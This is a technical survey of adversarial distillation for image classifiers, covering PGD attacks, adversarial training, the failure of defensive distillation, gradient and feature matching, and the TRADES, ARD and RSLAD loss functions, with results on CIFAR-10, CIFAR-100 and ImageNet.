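# Distilling adversarial robustness from a teacher network into a smaller student with soft labels

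## Background: adversarial inputs, adversarial training and knowledge distillation

Adversarial distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to classify images correctly even after an attacker has tampered with them. The student learns from a teacher, a usually larger network that already resists such tampering. The teacher assigns a probability to every class for each training image, and the student learns to reproduce those probabilities on an attacked copy of the image. The aim is a classifier that fits on a phone and is still hard to fool. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) began this line of work. Lee and Chung later found, in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025), that some of the most robust teachers available produce students that are less robust than networks trained without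 a teacher.

The method joins two older techniques, adversarial training and knowledge distillation.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an ordinary input plus a small change chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a photograph that a network correctly labels as a car and an altered copy that it labels as a cat.

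Measuring resistance to such inputs requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. Most work on adversarial distillation assumes a "white-box" attacker, who knows everything about the network, including its weights. The attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by at most 8/255 of the range, which is eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. Formally, the change δ must satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε = 8/255, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value.

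The limit on perturbation size is a convention. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it as a proxy for whether two images look the same to a person, and left better notions of similarity to future work. The threat model excludes attacks such as rotating the image or putting a sticker on the object.

Two measures describe a network's performance under this threat model. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack with a stated limit. The attack needs to be named because a weak one can give high robust accuracy to a network that a stronger attack would fool.

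The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an image x with correct label y it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to make the loss larger.
3. Move every value by a fixed small step α in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient.
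4. Clip any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit (the "projection").
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

One round of projected gradient descent (PGD) is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y))), where θ is the network's weights, L is the loss and Π is the clipping. The name is slightly confusing because the procedure climbs the loss, which means it descends on the negative of the loss. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps, which is why authors write "PGD-20" and not just "PGD".

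Whether PGD finds nearly the worst possible change is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that gradient-based attacks will not do much better. For final tests, most authors now add AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks.

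### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the attack as part of the training. It solves

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation finds the attacked version of each image, and the outer minimisation updates the weights so that the loss on the attacked versions goes down. In practice one runs PGD against the current network for each batch and then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale.

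It is not obvious that adversarial training works, because the network changes after every attack. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, guarantees that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss, but only if the function is smooth and the maximiser is exact. Neither condition holds for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this, but reported that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

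Adversarial training requires much more computation than ordinary training, since a ten-step attack adds ten gradient computations to every weight update. It also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

### Datasets and networks

Nearly all the experiments use small images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, many of which look alike, so models trained on it are much harder to defend. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, with photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. Older papers also use MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits.

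These choices have hardly changed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, still test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and *CARD* (2026) still pairs a WideResNet-34-10 teacher with a ResNet-18 student. This consistency allows comparison of results across seven years, but leaves little evidence on larger, more realistic images.

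The usual teacher is a WideResNet, a deep convolutional network with extra-wide layers. The numbers in its name are the depth and the widening factor, so WRN-34-10 has 34 layers, each ten times the standard width. Some recent teachers are as large as WRN-94-16. The usual students are ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, and MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. Goldblum and colleagues calculated that MobileNetV2 has about 5% of the parameters of WRN-34-10 and needs about 1.4% of the arithmetic for each image.

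### Why small networks gain less

Adversarial training works less well on small networks, which is the reason to distil. Mądry and colleagues explain that an ordinary classifier only has to separate points, while a robust one has to keep the whole box of allowed changes around each point on the correct side of the boundary, which takes a more complicated boundary. When they trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up assigning the same class to every image, although the same designs learned well from clean images.

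The effect is milder at the network sizes used in practice. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) compared networks trained with TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, and found a gap of about six points between the largest and the smallest. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 models per architecture with different methods and random seeds. They took each model at its most robust epoch and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified under attack. The table lists these results alongside the network sizes from Goldblum and colleagues.

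| Network | Parameters | Multiply-adds per image | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (TRADES, AutoAttack, 8/255) | Training images that no model learned robustly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 46.2 million | 13.3 billion | 53.08% | 1,559 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 1.1 billion | 49.23% | 5,217 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 187 million | 47.17% | 8,979 |

The image counts seem to be stronger evidence than the accuracies, because they hold across training methods, while the accuracies depend on the method used. With plain adversarial training, Goldblum and colleagues got accuracies under PGD-20 of 46.90% from MobileNetV2, 45.75% from WRN-34-10 and 44.46% from ResNet-18, so the smallest network did best. Larger networks tend to be more robust, but a poor training run can hide this.

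### Robust overfitting

Extra epochs rarely hurt in ordinary deep learning, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that they can greatly reduce robust accuracy in adversarial training, an effect called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the loss on attacked training images kept improving. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 (28.1% down to 21.4%), and the drop was larger on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255 (37.3% down to 14.5%).

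Early stopping was the simplest remedy for overfitting in adversarial training, and it worked best. Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and several kinds of data augmentation, but none of them alone improved much on early stopping, with the partial exception of extra unlabelled data. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched the published TRADES result (43.2% against 43.4% robust error), so much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from when people had saved the network.

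Every robust accuracy should therefore also be labelled as coming from the best checkpoint, saved at the peak, or from the last one. For plain adversarial training of ResNet-18, Zi and colleagues report 45.83% under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and 43.64% at the last. MobileNetV2 lost only 0.4 points in the same comparison, so overfitting may explain part of the odd ranking of sizes above, but not all of it, because MobileNetV2 was also slightly ahead at the best checkpoint.

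Comparing one method's best checkpoint with a rival's last can show a two-point gain that is unrelated to the method. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test-set score also inflates the result slightly, which choosing it on separate held-out data avoids. Lee and Chung (2025) measure how badly a student overfits by subtracting its last checkpoint's PGD-20 accuracy from its best checkpoint's.

### Knowledge distillation

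Knowledge distillation was originally a way to compress large networks into small ones, and was unrelated to adversarial attacks. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) observed that the probabilities a trained network assigns to incorrect classes carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is still far larger than the chance of it being mistaken for a carrot. A soft label, which is the full list of class probabilities, keeps this information, while a hard label ("BMW") discards it.

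A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logit zᵢ, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. For logits of 6, 2 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002, which is hardly different from a hard label. At T = 4 they are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the student can learn that the second class is a more likely mistake than the third. Teacher and student both use the raised temperature during training, and the student returns to T = 1 afterwards.

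On MNIST, a large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained only on hard labels made 146. The smaller network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20.

The usual loss mixes soft and hard labels:

loss = α · T² · KL(teacher || student) + (1 − α) · CE(label, student)

CE is the cross-entropy with the correct class, and α sets the balance between the two terms. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p || q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions agree. Hinton and colleagues wrote the soft term as a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by the teacher's entropy. That entropy does not depend on the student, so both forms give the same gradients.

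The factor T² keeps the gradients of the two terms at a similar scale. Without it, the gradient of the soft term with respect to a student logit zᵢ is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, where pᵢ is the teacher's probability. A high temperature also pushes all probabilities together, so the difference qᵢ − pᵢ shrinks roughly as 1/T. With N classes, teacher logits vᵢ and both sets of logits centred on zero, the gradient is approximately (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(N·T²). The gradient of the hard-label term does not shrink with T. Goldblum and colleagues used T = 30 for CIFAR-10, which makes T² 900, so the soft labels would have very little effect on training without the factor.

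The order of the arguments in KL also matters, because the divergence is not symmetric. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), KL(p || q) is 0.37 and KL(q || p) is 0.51. Here the target always comes first. Lee and Chung also write it that way, as do Papernot and colleagues, but Goldblum and colleagues and Zi and colleagues put the student first. The student-first order is probably a habit of notation, since the KL function in the PyTorch software library takes the student's output first and the target second, but anyone who implements a loss from one of these papers should check the code.

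### Defensive distillation and its defeat

The first attempt to gain robustness through distillation, which Papernot and colleagues called defensive distillation, did not use a robust teacher. They trained a network at a high temperature on ordinary images, then trained a second network of the same architecture on the first one's soft labels at the same temperature. At test time they set the temperature back to 1. The success rate of their attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, which they attributed to a smoother classifier. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016), Papernot and McDaniel reported that the defence also worked against FGSM.

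That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the defense fails. A network trained at T = 100 learns logits about 100 times larger than normal to compensate for the division by T. When that division is removed at test time, the softmax saturates, giving one class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the gradient becomes so small that it rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The attacks failed because they had no gradient to follow. But multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change which of them is largest, so the misclassified images close to the originals were still there. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again inside a slightly modified attack and made the network classify 96.4% of MNIST images as a class of their choosing. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an unprotected network.

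Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), used stronger attacks that reached 100% success on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature, which was varied from 1 to 100, and the size of the change an attacker needed. FGSM still failed even after the division, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original defence. This kind of problem is called gradient masking, where a defence hides the gradient from the attacker but leaves the errors in place.

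Goldblum and colleagues repeated the check with modern networks before proposing their own method. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images to 94.75% clean accuracy, then distilled it at T = 30 into another ResNet-18 (94.92%) and a MobileNetV2 (93.53%). The teacher and both students had 0.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Since soft labels from a non-robust teacher did not make the students robust, the obvious next step was to change the teacher.

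## Is it enough to distil on clean inputs?

Given a robust teacher, ordinary distillation on unmodified images is the option that takes the least compute, because it skips the training attacks. On one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Goldblum and colleagues distilled a MobileNetV2 on clean CIFAR-10 images in 5.13 hours. For the same number of weight updates, their own method, ARD, which makes the student match the teacher on attacked images, took 41.06 hours, and plain adversarial training took 41.09. Someone still has to train the teacher adversarially, but the same teacher can be reused for any number of students.

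### What soft labels alone pass on

In Goldblum and colleagues' first experiments, students distilled only on clean images kept much of their teacher's robustness, but most of that robustness disappeared with larger teachers and a harder dataset. In the first experiments, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher with 44.46% robust accuracy under PGD-20 produced a MobileNetV2 student with 38.21% and a ResNet-18 student with 40.13%. In the table, "AT" means adversarial training, every student is a MobileNetV2, and the loss contains no hard labels.

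| Dataset | Teacher | Teacher clean | Teacher robust (PGD-20) | Student clean | Student robust (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AT ResNet-18 | 76.54% | 44.46% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | AT WRN-34-10 | 84.41% | 45.75% | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES WRN-34-10 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | AT WRN-34-10 | 59.9% | 28.36% | 25.54% | 1.30% |

The CIFAR-100 student classifies poorly even on clean inputs. Moving 5% of the loss weight to hard labels raised its clean accuracy to 75.94%, but its robust accuracy fell to 0.02%.

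The student with 5.46% robust accuracy is the strangest of the four. Its clean accuracy is eight points higher than its teacher's and close to the 93.53% that MobileNetV2 reached with a non-robust teacher. This may be because the WideResNet classifies nearly all of its own training images correctly, which makes training on its soft labels much like training on hard labels. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) similarly argue in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* that the outputs of a very accurate teacher resemble the true labels, which limits what a student can learn from them.

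The effect of real hard labels fits this explanation. With the ResNet-18 teacher, giving them 1% of the loss weight cut the student's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 28.36%, and 5% cut it to 9.65%. At 10%, the student had 92.34% clean and 7.96% robust accuracy, close to the WideResNet student's results. Temperature mattered much less. Robust accuracy was between 38% and 39% at every temperature tried from 10 to 100, and 35.44% at a temperature of 1.

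None of this explains why the ResNet-18 was such a good teacher, and Goldblum and colleagues did not offer a reason.

### Why agreement at the training images is not enough

Distilling on clean inputs trains the student to match the teacher only on the original images, but an attacker can make any allowed change to them.

Take the margin m(x), the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the runner-up. The attacker wins when m falls below zero. If the network is roughly linear inside the box, the largest drop that the attacker can cause is

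ε · Σᵢ |∂m/∂xᵢ|

where the sum runs over all the colour values. A CIFAR image has 3,072 of them, so small slopes add up. Suppose that teacher and student both have a margin of exactly 2 on some image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 8/255. If the teacher's average slope is 0.005, its margin falls to about 1.5 in the worst case and the label survives. If the student's average slope is 0.03, its margin falls to about −0.9 and the label flips. The distillation loss on this image can be zero for both networks, because it compares ten outputs and none of the slopes.

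More training images help because they make the student match the teacher at more points. Without data augmentation, the MobileNetV2 student distilled from the ResNet-18 had 32.05% robust accuracy. Random flips raised this to 35.39%, random crops to 37.31%, and both together to the 38.21% in the table. Adding adversarial images generated against the teacher raised it only slightly further, to 38.33%, probably because the teacher and student are weak at different points.

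### Stronger attacks on clean-input students

The 38.21% comes from PGD-20 alone, and there is some reason to doubt it. Vaishnavi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 student, a temperature of 30 and no hard labels. They limited the total (Euclidean) length of the change to the input to 1.0, rather than limiting the change to each value. Under the usual attack, the students looked about as robust as the original paper had suggested. The researchers then divided the logits by 30 inside the attack, as in training, and used AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Robust accuracy dropped to 20.89% for the student of a VGG11 (an older, simpler convolutional network) and to 2.83% for the student of a ResNet-18. They attribute the earlier apparent robustness to vanishing gradients, the same problem that had discredited defensive distillation.

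This probably does not invalidate the original result. The student that Goldblum and colleagues distilled at a temperature of 1 has no inflated logits to correct, and it still scored 35.44%. The networks and the threat model also differed.

*MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tested plain clean-input distillation with the full AutoAttack and measured 0% robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But its loss seems to have given hard labels 5% of the weight, which alone would destroy most of the robustness. The 38.21% is best read as an upper limit, because a stronger attack might lower it.

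### Matching input gradients

If the student's input gradients are the problem, one can train it to match the teacher's. The input gradient, ∇ₓCE(f(x), y), measures how the classification loss changes with each colour value in the image. It contains 3,072 numbers per CIFAR-10 image, compared with ten in a soft label, and computing it doesn't require an adversarial attack.

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, add one term to the usual distillation loss:

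λ · ‖∇ₓCE(student(x), y) − ∇ₓCE(teacher(x), y)‖₂

They call the method knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment (KDIGA), and they support it with a theorem. Call a classifier δ-robust if no change of up to δ per value alters its prediction on any image in the dataset. The theorem says that if the teacher is δ-robust, the student is at least δ-robust, under two assumptions:

1. The student is "perfect", meaning that every term of its training loss is exactly zero on every image.
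2. Both networks are linear across the whole region in which the teacher is robust.

Zero loss means the student and teacher have the same outputs and gradients at x. A linear function is determined by its value and gradient at one point, so the two networks agree throughout the region. Without the gradient term, the difference between the networks is zero at x but can have any slope, which is the gap described above.

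The argument has two weak steps. First, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the logit gradients, and the proof relies on equal sums having equal parts. That holds for the margin between two classes but not for three or more. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the weights are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The logit gradients of teacher and student could then differ by 0, 1 and −2 for some pixel, and the weighted sums would still match. Second, the hard-label loss is zero only when the correct class has a probability of exactly 1. The loss gradient is then also zero, however the network behaves nearby, so the alignment term no longer constrains anything. Dropping the hard-label term repairs the second step but not the first. The theorem is better treated as motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

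Shao and colleagues also prove a bound that needs neither assumption. For any allowed change, the losses of student and teacher differ by at most the sum of the two networks' departures from linearity, their losses on the clean image, and δ times the distance between their input gradients. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, gradient alignment brought the student's gradients about as close to the teacher's as ARD did (0.587 and 0.569 apart, compared with 1.958 for plain distillation). The aligned student was less linear, though, with a departure of 4.9 at 8/255, against 3.0 for the ARD student. Only a loss below about 0.69 guarantees a correct prediction, so a bound containing a term of 4.9 cannot guarantee one. The bound may still help explain why matching gradients at the clean image is not enough near the limits of the allowed change.

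With a TRADES WideResNet as teacher and a MobileNetV2 as student, alignment raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 from 5.97% to 17.81%, and clean accuracy from 92.56% to 93.03%. Shao and colleagues call this robust accuracy comparable to that of ARD, which scored 20.73% in their tests. At the smaller perturbation limit of 4/255, ARD scored 49.49% and alignment 30.16%. They gave hard labels half of the loss weight in every method, and acknowledge that ARD does better without hard labels. In the original ARD experiments, which used the same kind of teacher and student, the student reached 50.42% with no hard labels.

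The ImageNet results are more favourable, partly because the attacks were weaker. ARD did not converge on ImageNet in this set-up. With plain distillation, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 passed almost no robustness to a ResNet-18, which scored 1.5% under PGD-40 with a limit of 0.003 (less than 1/255). Alignment raised this to 37.5% but lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. Under AutoAttack on 1,000 images, the aligned student scored 31.9% and the teacher 42.5%. At a limit of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), their AutoAttack scores were 3.9% and 30.0%.

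The earlier *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (Chan, Tay and Ong, 2019) uses a less direct way to match gradients. It trains a small extra network, the discriminator, to distinguish the teacher's input gradients from the student's, and trains the student to make them indistinguishable. A second term penalises the squared difference between the two gradients. Both terms helped on CIFAR-100, where the full method reached 21.7% accuracy under PGD-20, against 16.0% without the squared difference and 3.9% without the discriminator.

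The CIFAR-10 student with the best scores had a two-layer teacher that had learned robustness on handwritten digits. A classifier built on the teacher's frozen features scored 33.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.12% under PGD-20, while the student, a WideResNet, scored 93.6% and 43.5%. The teacher had almost no robustness on CIFAR-10, so the student can hardly have inherited its own from there. Shao and colleagues also found a student more robust than its teacher on ImageNet, where an ordinarily trained vision transformer had 6.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.003 and its ResNet-18 student had 25.0%. Gradient matching may therefore work partly by smoothing the student, regardless of what the teacher knows about the task.

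Weak attacks may also overstate the robustness of the digit-taught student. Its robust accuracy fell from 63.6% with 5 PGD steps to 56.9% with 10 and 43.5% with 20, the most tested. Over the same step counts, an adversarially trained network went from 55.5% to 47.3% to 45.9%, levelling off by 20 steps. Another student trained by Chan and colleagues fell from 32.4% at 20 steps to 18.7% at 100. Their most reliable variant, with a teacher trained on Tiny-ImageNet, still had 43.0% robust accuracy at 100 steps, close to the 45.3% from adversarial training.

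Gradient matching also reduces the time saved by distilling on clean inputs, since each update has to differentiate through a gradient. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, an epoch of gradient matching took 347 seconds, compared with 815 for adversarial training with 7 attack steps.

### Matching internal features

A network's features are the values its inner layers compute before the last layer turns them into logits. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, found that most of a robust network's robustness depends on its features. They divided an adversarially trained WideResNet into 17 blocks, reset the last few and retrained only those on clean images. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 held steady or rose slightly when they retrained just the final blocks, but dropped suddenly when they retrained earlier blocks too.

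They then moved a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 using only clean images. Freezing the features and retraining the last layer gave 72.05% clean and 17.70% robust accuracy. Retraining all the layers, with a penalty on the distance between the new features and the original ones, gave 79.35% and 17.61%. With a negligible penalty, the network reached 89.07% clean accuracy but only 0.61% robust accuracy. All three robust accuracies are well below the 45.84% of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The new network also starts from the old one's weights, so it cannot be smaller.

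Robust representation matching, the method of Vaishnavi and colleagues, removes that restriction. The student starts from scratch, can have a different architecture, and learns to match the direction of the teacher's last-layer features, measured by cosine similarity. A hard-label term with a small weight trains the output layer. With a ResNet-18 teacher, a ResNet-50 student reached 80.32% clean accuracy and 48.67% accuracy under AutoPGD at 8/255. Adversarial training gave the same network 85.50% and 48.38%.

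The paper's headline 58-fold speed-up comes from comparing the method with adversarial training that lacks the same engineering improvements. When adversarial training had those improvements, it took 193 minutes, compared with 32 for the student. The advantage shrinks to an average factor of 2.7 when the teacher's training time is included. On a simplified version of ImageNet with larger images, the saving was greater (14 hours against 254), but robust accuracy was 67.90%, compared with 84.36% for adversarial training.

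MixACM, by Awais and colleagues, matches the student's features to the teacher's at several depths. It records the highest activation in each channel of each block, rescales these values, and penalises the squared distance between the student's values and the teacher's. The training images are "mixup" images, weighted averages of two photographs with correspondingly averaged labels, so the student is trained at points between the real images. A WRN-34-10 student trained this way reached 90.76% clean accuracy and 53.93% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for a TRADES network of the same size.

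In their ablation, the student's accuracy under PGD-100 was 0.21% with soft labels alone, 48.38% with feature matching alone, and 56.65% with the full method. Matching only the first layer gave 0.31%, so the robustness from feature matching comes from the deeper layers.

Nearly all of these successes involve large students. The table lists the students roughly from largest to smallest and compares each with the same network after adversarial training. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The adversarially trained MobileNetV2 comes from Goldblum and colleagues because Shao and colleagues did not train their own.

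| Student | Method | Clean-input student | Adversarial training | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-32-10 | Gradient matching, Chan and colleagues | 43.0% | 45.3% | PGD-100 |
| ResNet-50 | Feature matching, Vaishnavi and colleagues | 48.67% | 48.38% | AutoPGD |
| WRN-16-10 | MixACM, Awais and colleagues | 43.64% | 44.51% | AutoAttack |
| WRN-16-5 | MixACM, Awais and colleagues | 36.95% | 48.11% | PGD-20 |
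| MobileNetV2 | Gradient matching, Shao and colleagues | 17.81% | 46.90% | PGD-20 |
| WRN-10-1 | MixACM, Awais and colleagues | 1.15% | 38.85% | PGD-20 |

The student's own size seems to matter more than its size relative to the teacher. The WRN-16-10 student did about equally well under PGD-20 with a teacher twice its size (48.09%) and with one eleven times its size (47.18%). A small network probably has too little capacity to reproduce a large network's robust features well enough to be robust itself.

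The attacks in the table also differ in strength. The WRN-16-10 had 47.31% accuracy under AutoPGD with cross-entropy loss and 43.64% under the full AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 the gap was wider, 27.96% against 22.02%. The ResNet-50 was tested only with that form of AutoPGD, so its result may be a few points too high.

### When clean inputs are enough

Clean inputs are not enough for a phone-sized student that has to withstand adversarial perturbations of 8/255. Saving time is also a weak reason to use them, because a faster version of ARD that reuses attack computations took 5.15 hours, practically the same as clean distillation. This version of ARD gave a MobileNetV2 37.07% robust accuracy, compared with 21.69% for clean distillation from the same teacher.

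The case for distilling on clean inputs is much stronger for a student at least as large as a WRN-16-10, provided that a robust teacher already exists and the student matches its features as well as its soft labels. With MixACM, a WRN-16-10 reached 89.93% clean accuracy, six points higher than with adversarial training, while its accuracy under AutoAttack was less than one point lower. MixACM could be a sensible choice for someone who cares mainly about clean accuracy but also wants reasonable robustness.

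Scarce data is another good reason to train on clean inputs. When Shafahi and colleagues had only a few CIFAR-100 images per class, retraining the last layer of a robust ImageNet network on clean images gave better clean and robust accuracy than fine-tuning on adversarial images, and was three times faster. With more images per class, fine-tuning on adversarial images gave the more robust network.

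Plain soft-label distillation is still worth a five-hour trial when a robust teacher is available, since it occasionally works, as in the ResNet-18 result. The trial should give hard labels no weight, and the test should use AutoAttack on the logits divided by the training temperature. If the student is far more accurate on clean images than its teacher, it has probably learned little beyond the labels.

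## The loss: matching a robust teacher on attacked inputs

A student distilled on clean images matches its teacher on those images but can differ from it everywhere nearby. Adversarial distillation closes this gap by computing the loss on attacked images. Methods differ in the attack that turns an image x into an attacked copy x′ and in the outer loss, which the weight update then lowers. We can understand the outer loss while taking x′ as given.

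Below, S(x) and T(x) are the class probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to x, and y is the correct label. In plain adversarial training, the outer loss is CE(y, S(x′)), the cross-entropy between the hard label y and the student's prediction on the attacked image x′. TRADES, ARD and RSLAD (robust soft label adversarial distillation, the method of Zi and colleagues) each replace the hard label with a soft one, but they get it from different sources.

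### TRADES: the network as its own teacher

TRADES has no separate teacher, and it began as an attempt to separate two kinds of mistake. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error, which is the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an allowed change can flip them. Lowering the clean error can raise the boundary error, and vice versa. In the paper's toy example, the inputs are points on a line cut into segments of length ε, with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every unperturbed point correctly has a boundary within ε of every point, so an attacker can flip any of its predictions. A classifier that gives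 every point the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

For a two-class network whose score f(x) is positive for one class and negative for the other, Zhang and colleagues proved that

robust error − lowest possible clean error ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess clean loss) + E[ max φ(f(x′)·f(x)/λ) ]

Here φ is a differentiable substitute for counting errors, ψ⁻¹ is an increasing function that converts excess loss into excess errors, λ is any positive number, and the maximum runs over all allowed x′. The last term is large when the score changes sign between x and x′, and it does not involve the label.

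The step from this theorem to a ten-class network is heuristic. Zhang and colleagues dropped ψ⁻¹ and used cross-entropy for both terms. Later papers write the second term as a KL divergence, which gives the usual form:

TRADES loss = CE(y, f(x)) + β · KL(f(x) || f(x′))

The weight β is 1/λ in the original notation. Zi and colleagues call the same weight λ, so a λ of 6 in their notation equals a λ of 1/6 in the original.

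The KL term is a distillation loss with f(x) as the target and f(x′) as the prediction. Zi and colleagues therefore describe TRADES as self-distillation, in which one network is both teacher and student. Unlike an outside teacher's output, this target adds no information about the right answer. A network that outputs the same probabilities for every image has a KL term of zero. A network trained with TRADES learns about the classes only from the cross-entropy on clean images, so the method needs hard labels.

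The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and tested it with 20 PGD steps. At β = 0.1 it had 91.31% clean and 26.53% robust accuracy, at β = 1 it had 87.01% and 44.68%, and at β = 5 it had 81.72% and 50.64%. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 therefore added about 18 points of robust accuracy and lost about four points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 added only about six and lost about five.

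### Which prediction is the target?

The original paper is ambiguous about which of the two predictions is the target. Zhang and colleagues write the loss as L(f(x), y) + L(f(x), f(x′))/λ and add that one can exchange the two arguments of the second term. Since the label comes second in the first term, a literal reading would make the attacked prediction the target. But they also say that they start the attack from a slightly perturbed image because the second term is at its minimum at x, where its gradient is zero. For cross-entropy this is true only if the clean prediction is the target, which is probably what they meant.

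Later papers mostly agree. Zi and colleagues write KL(f(x′), f(x)), which means the same thing because their notation puts the student first. However, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the attacked prediction first and uses the double bar, which normally means that the first distribution is the target.

Besides the order, an implementer needs to check whether the code detaches the clean prediction, that is, treats it as a constant when computing gradients. Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode differentiates the whole loss with respect to the weights, treating neither prediction as a constant.

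### ARD: a fixed teacher

ARD keeps the structure of the KL term but takes the target from a separate, already trained network. With t as the temperature, the outer loss of Goldblum and colleagues is

ARD loss = α · t² · KL(Tᵗ(x) || Sᵗ(x′)) + (1 − α) · CE(y, Sᵗ(x))

The superscript t marks probabilities computed at temperature t. The first term trains the student to match, on the attacked image, the teacher's probabilities for the clean image. The second is an ordinary classification loss on the clean image. By default α is 1, which removes the second term. This works because the teacher's probabilities already include its prediction of the correct class.

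ARD's formula requires the student to reproduce the teacher's clean prediction everywhere in the box of allowed changes. This is stricter than mimicking the teacher throughout the box, which is how Goldblum and colleagues describe ARD, because the teacher's own prediction shifts under attack. A student that met this requirement perfectly would be more robust than its teacher. This may help explain why a MobileNetV2 trained with ARD reached 50.22% accuracy under PGD-20 when its ResNet-18 teacher reached 44.46%.

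### RSLAD: soft labels in every term

RSLAD uses the teacher's clean prediction as the target for both inputs:

RSLAD loss = (1 − α) · KL(T(x) || S(x)) + α · KL(T(x) || S(x′))

Zi and colleagues fix the temperature at 1. They also use the teacher's soft label to generate the attack, whereas ARD uses the hard label y. RSLAD therefore never uses y during the student's training, so in principle it could train a student on unlabelled images.

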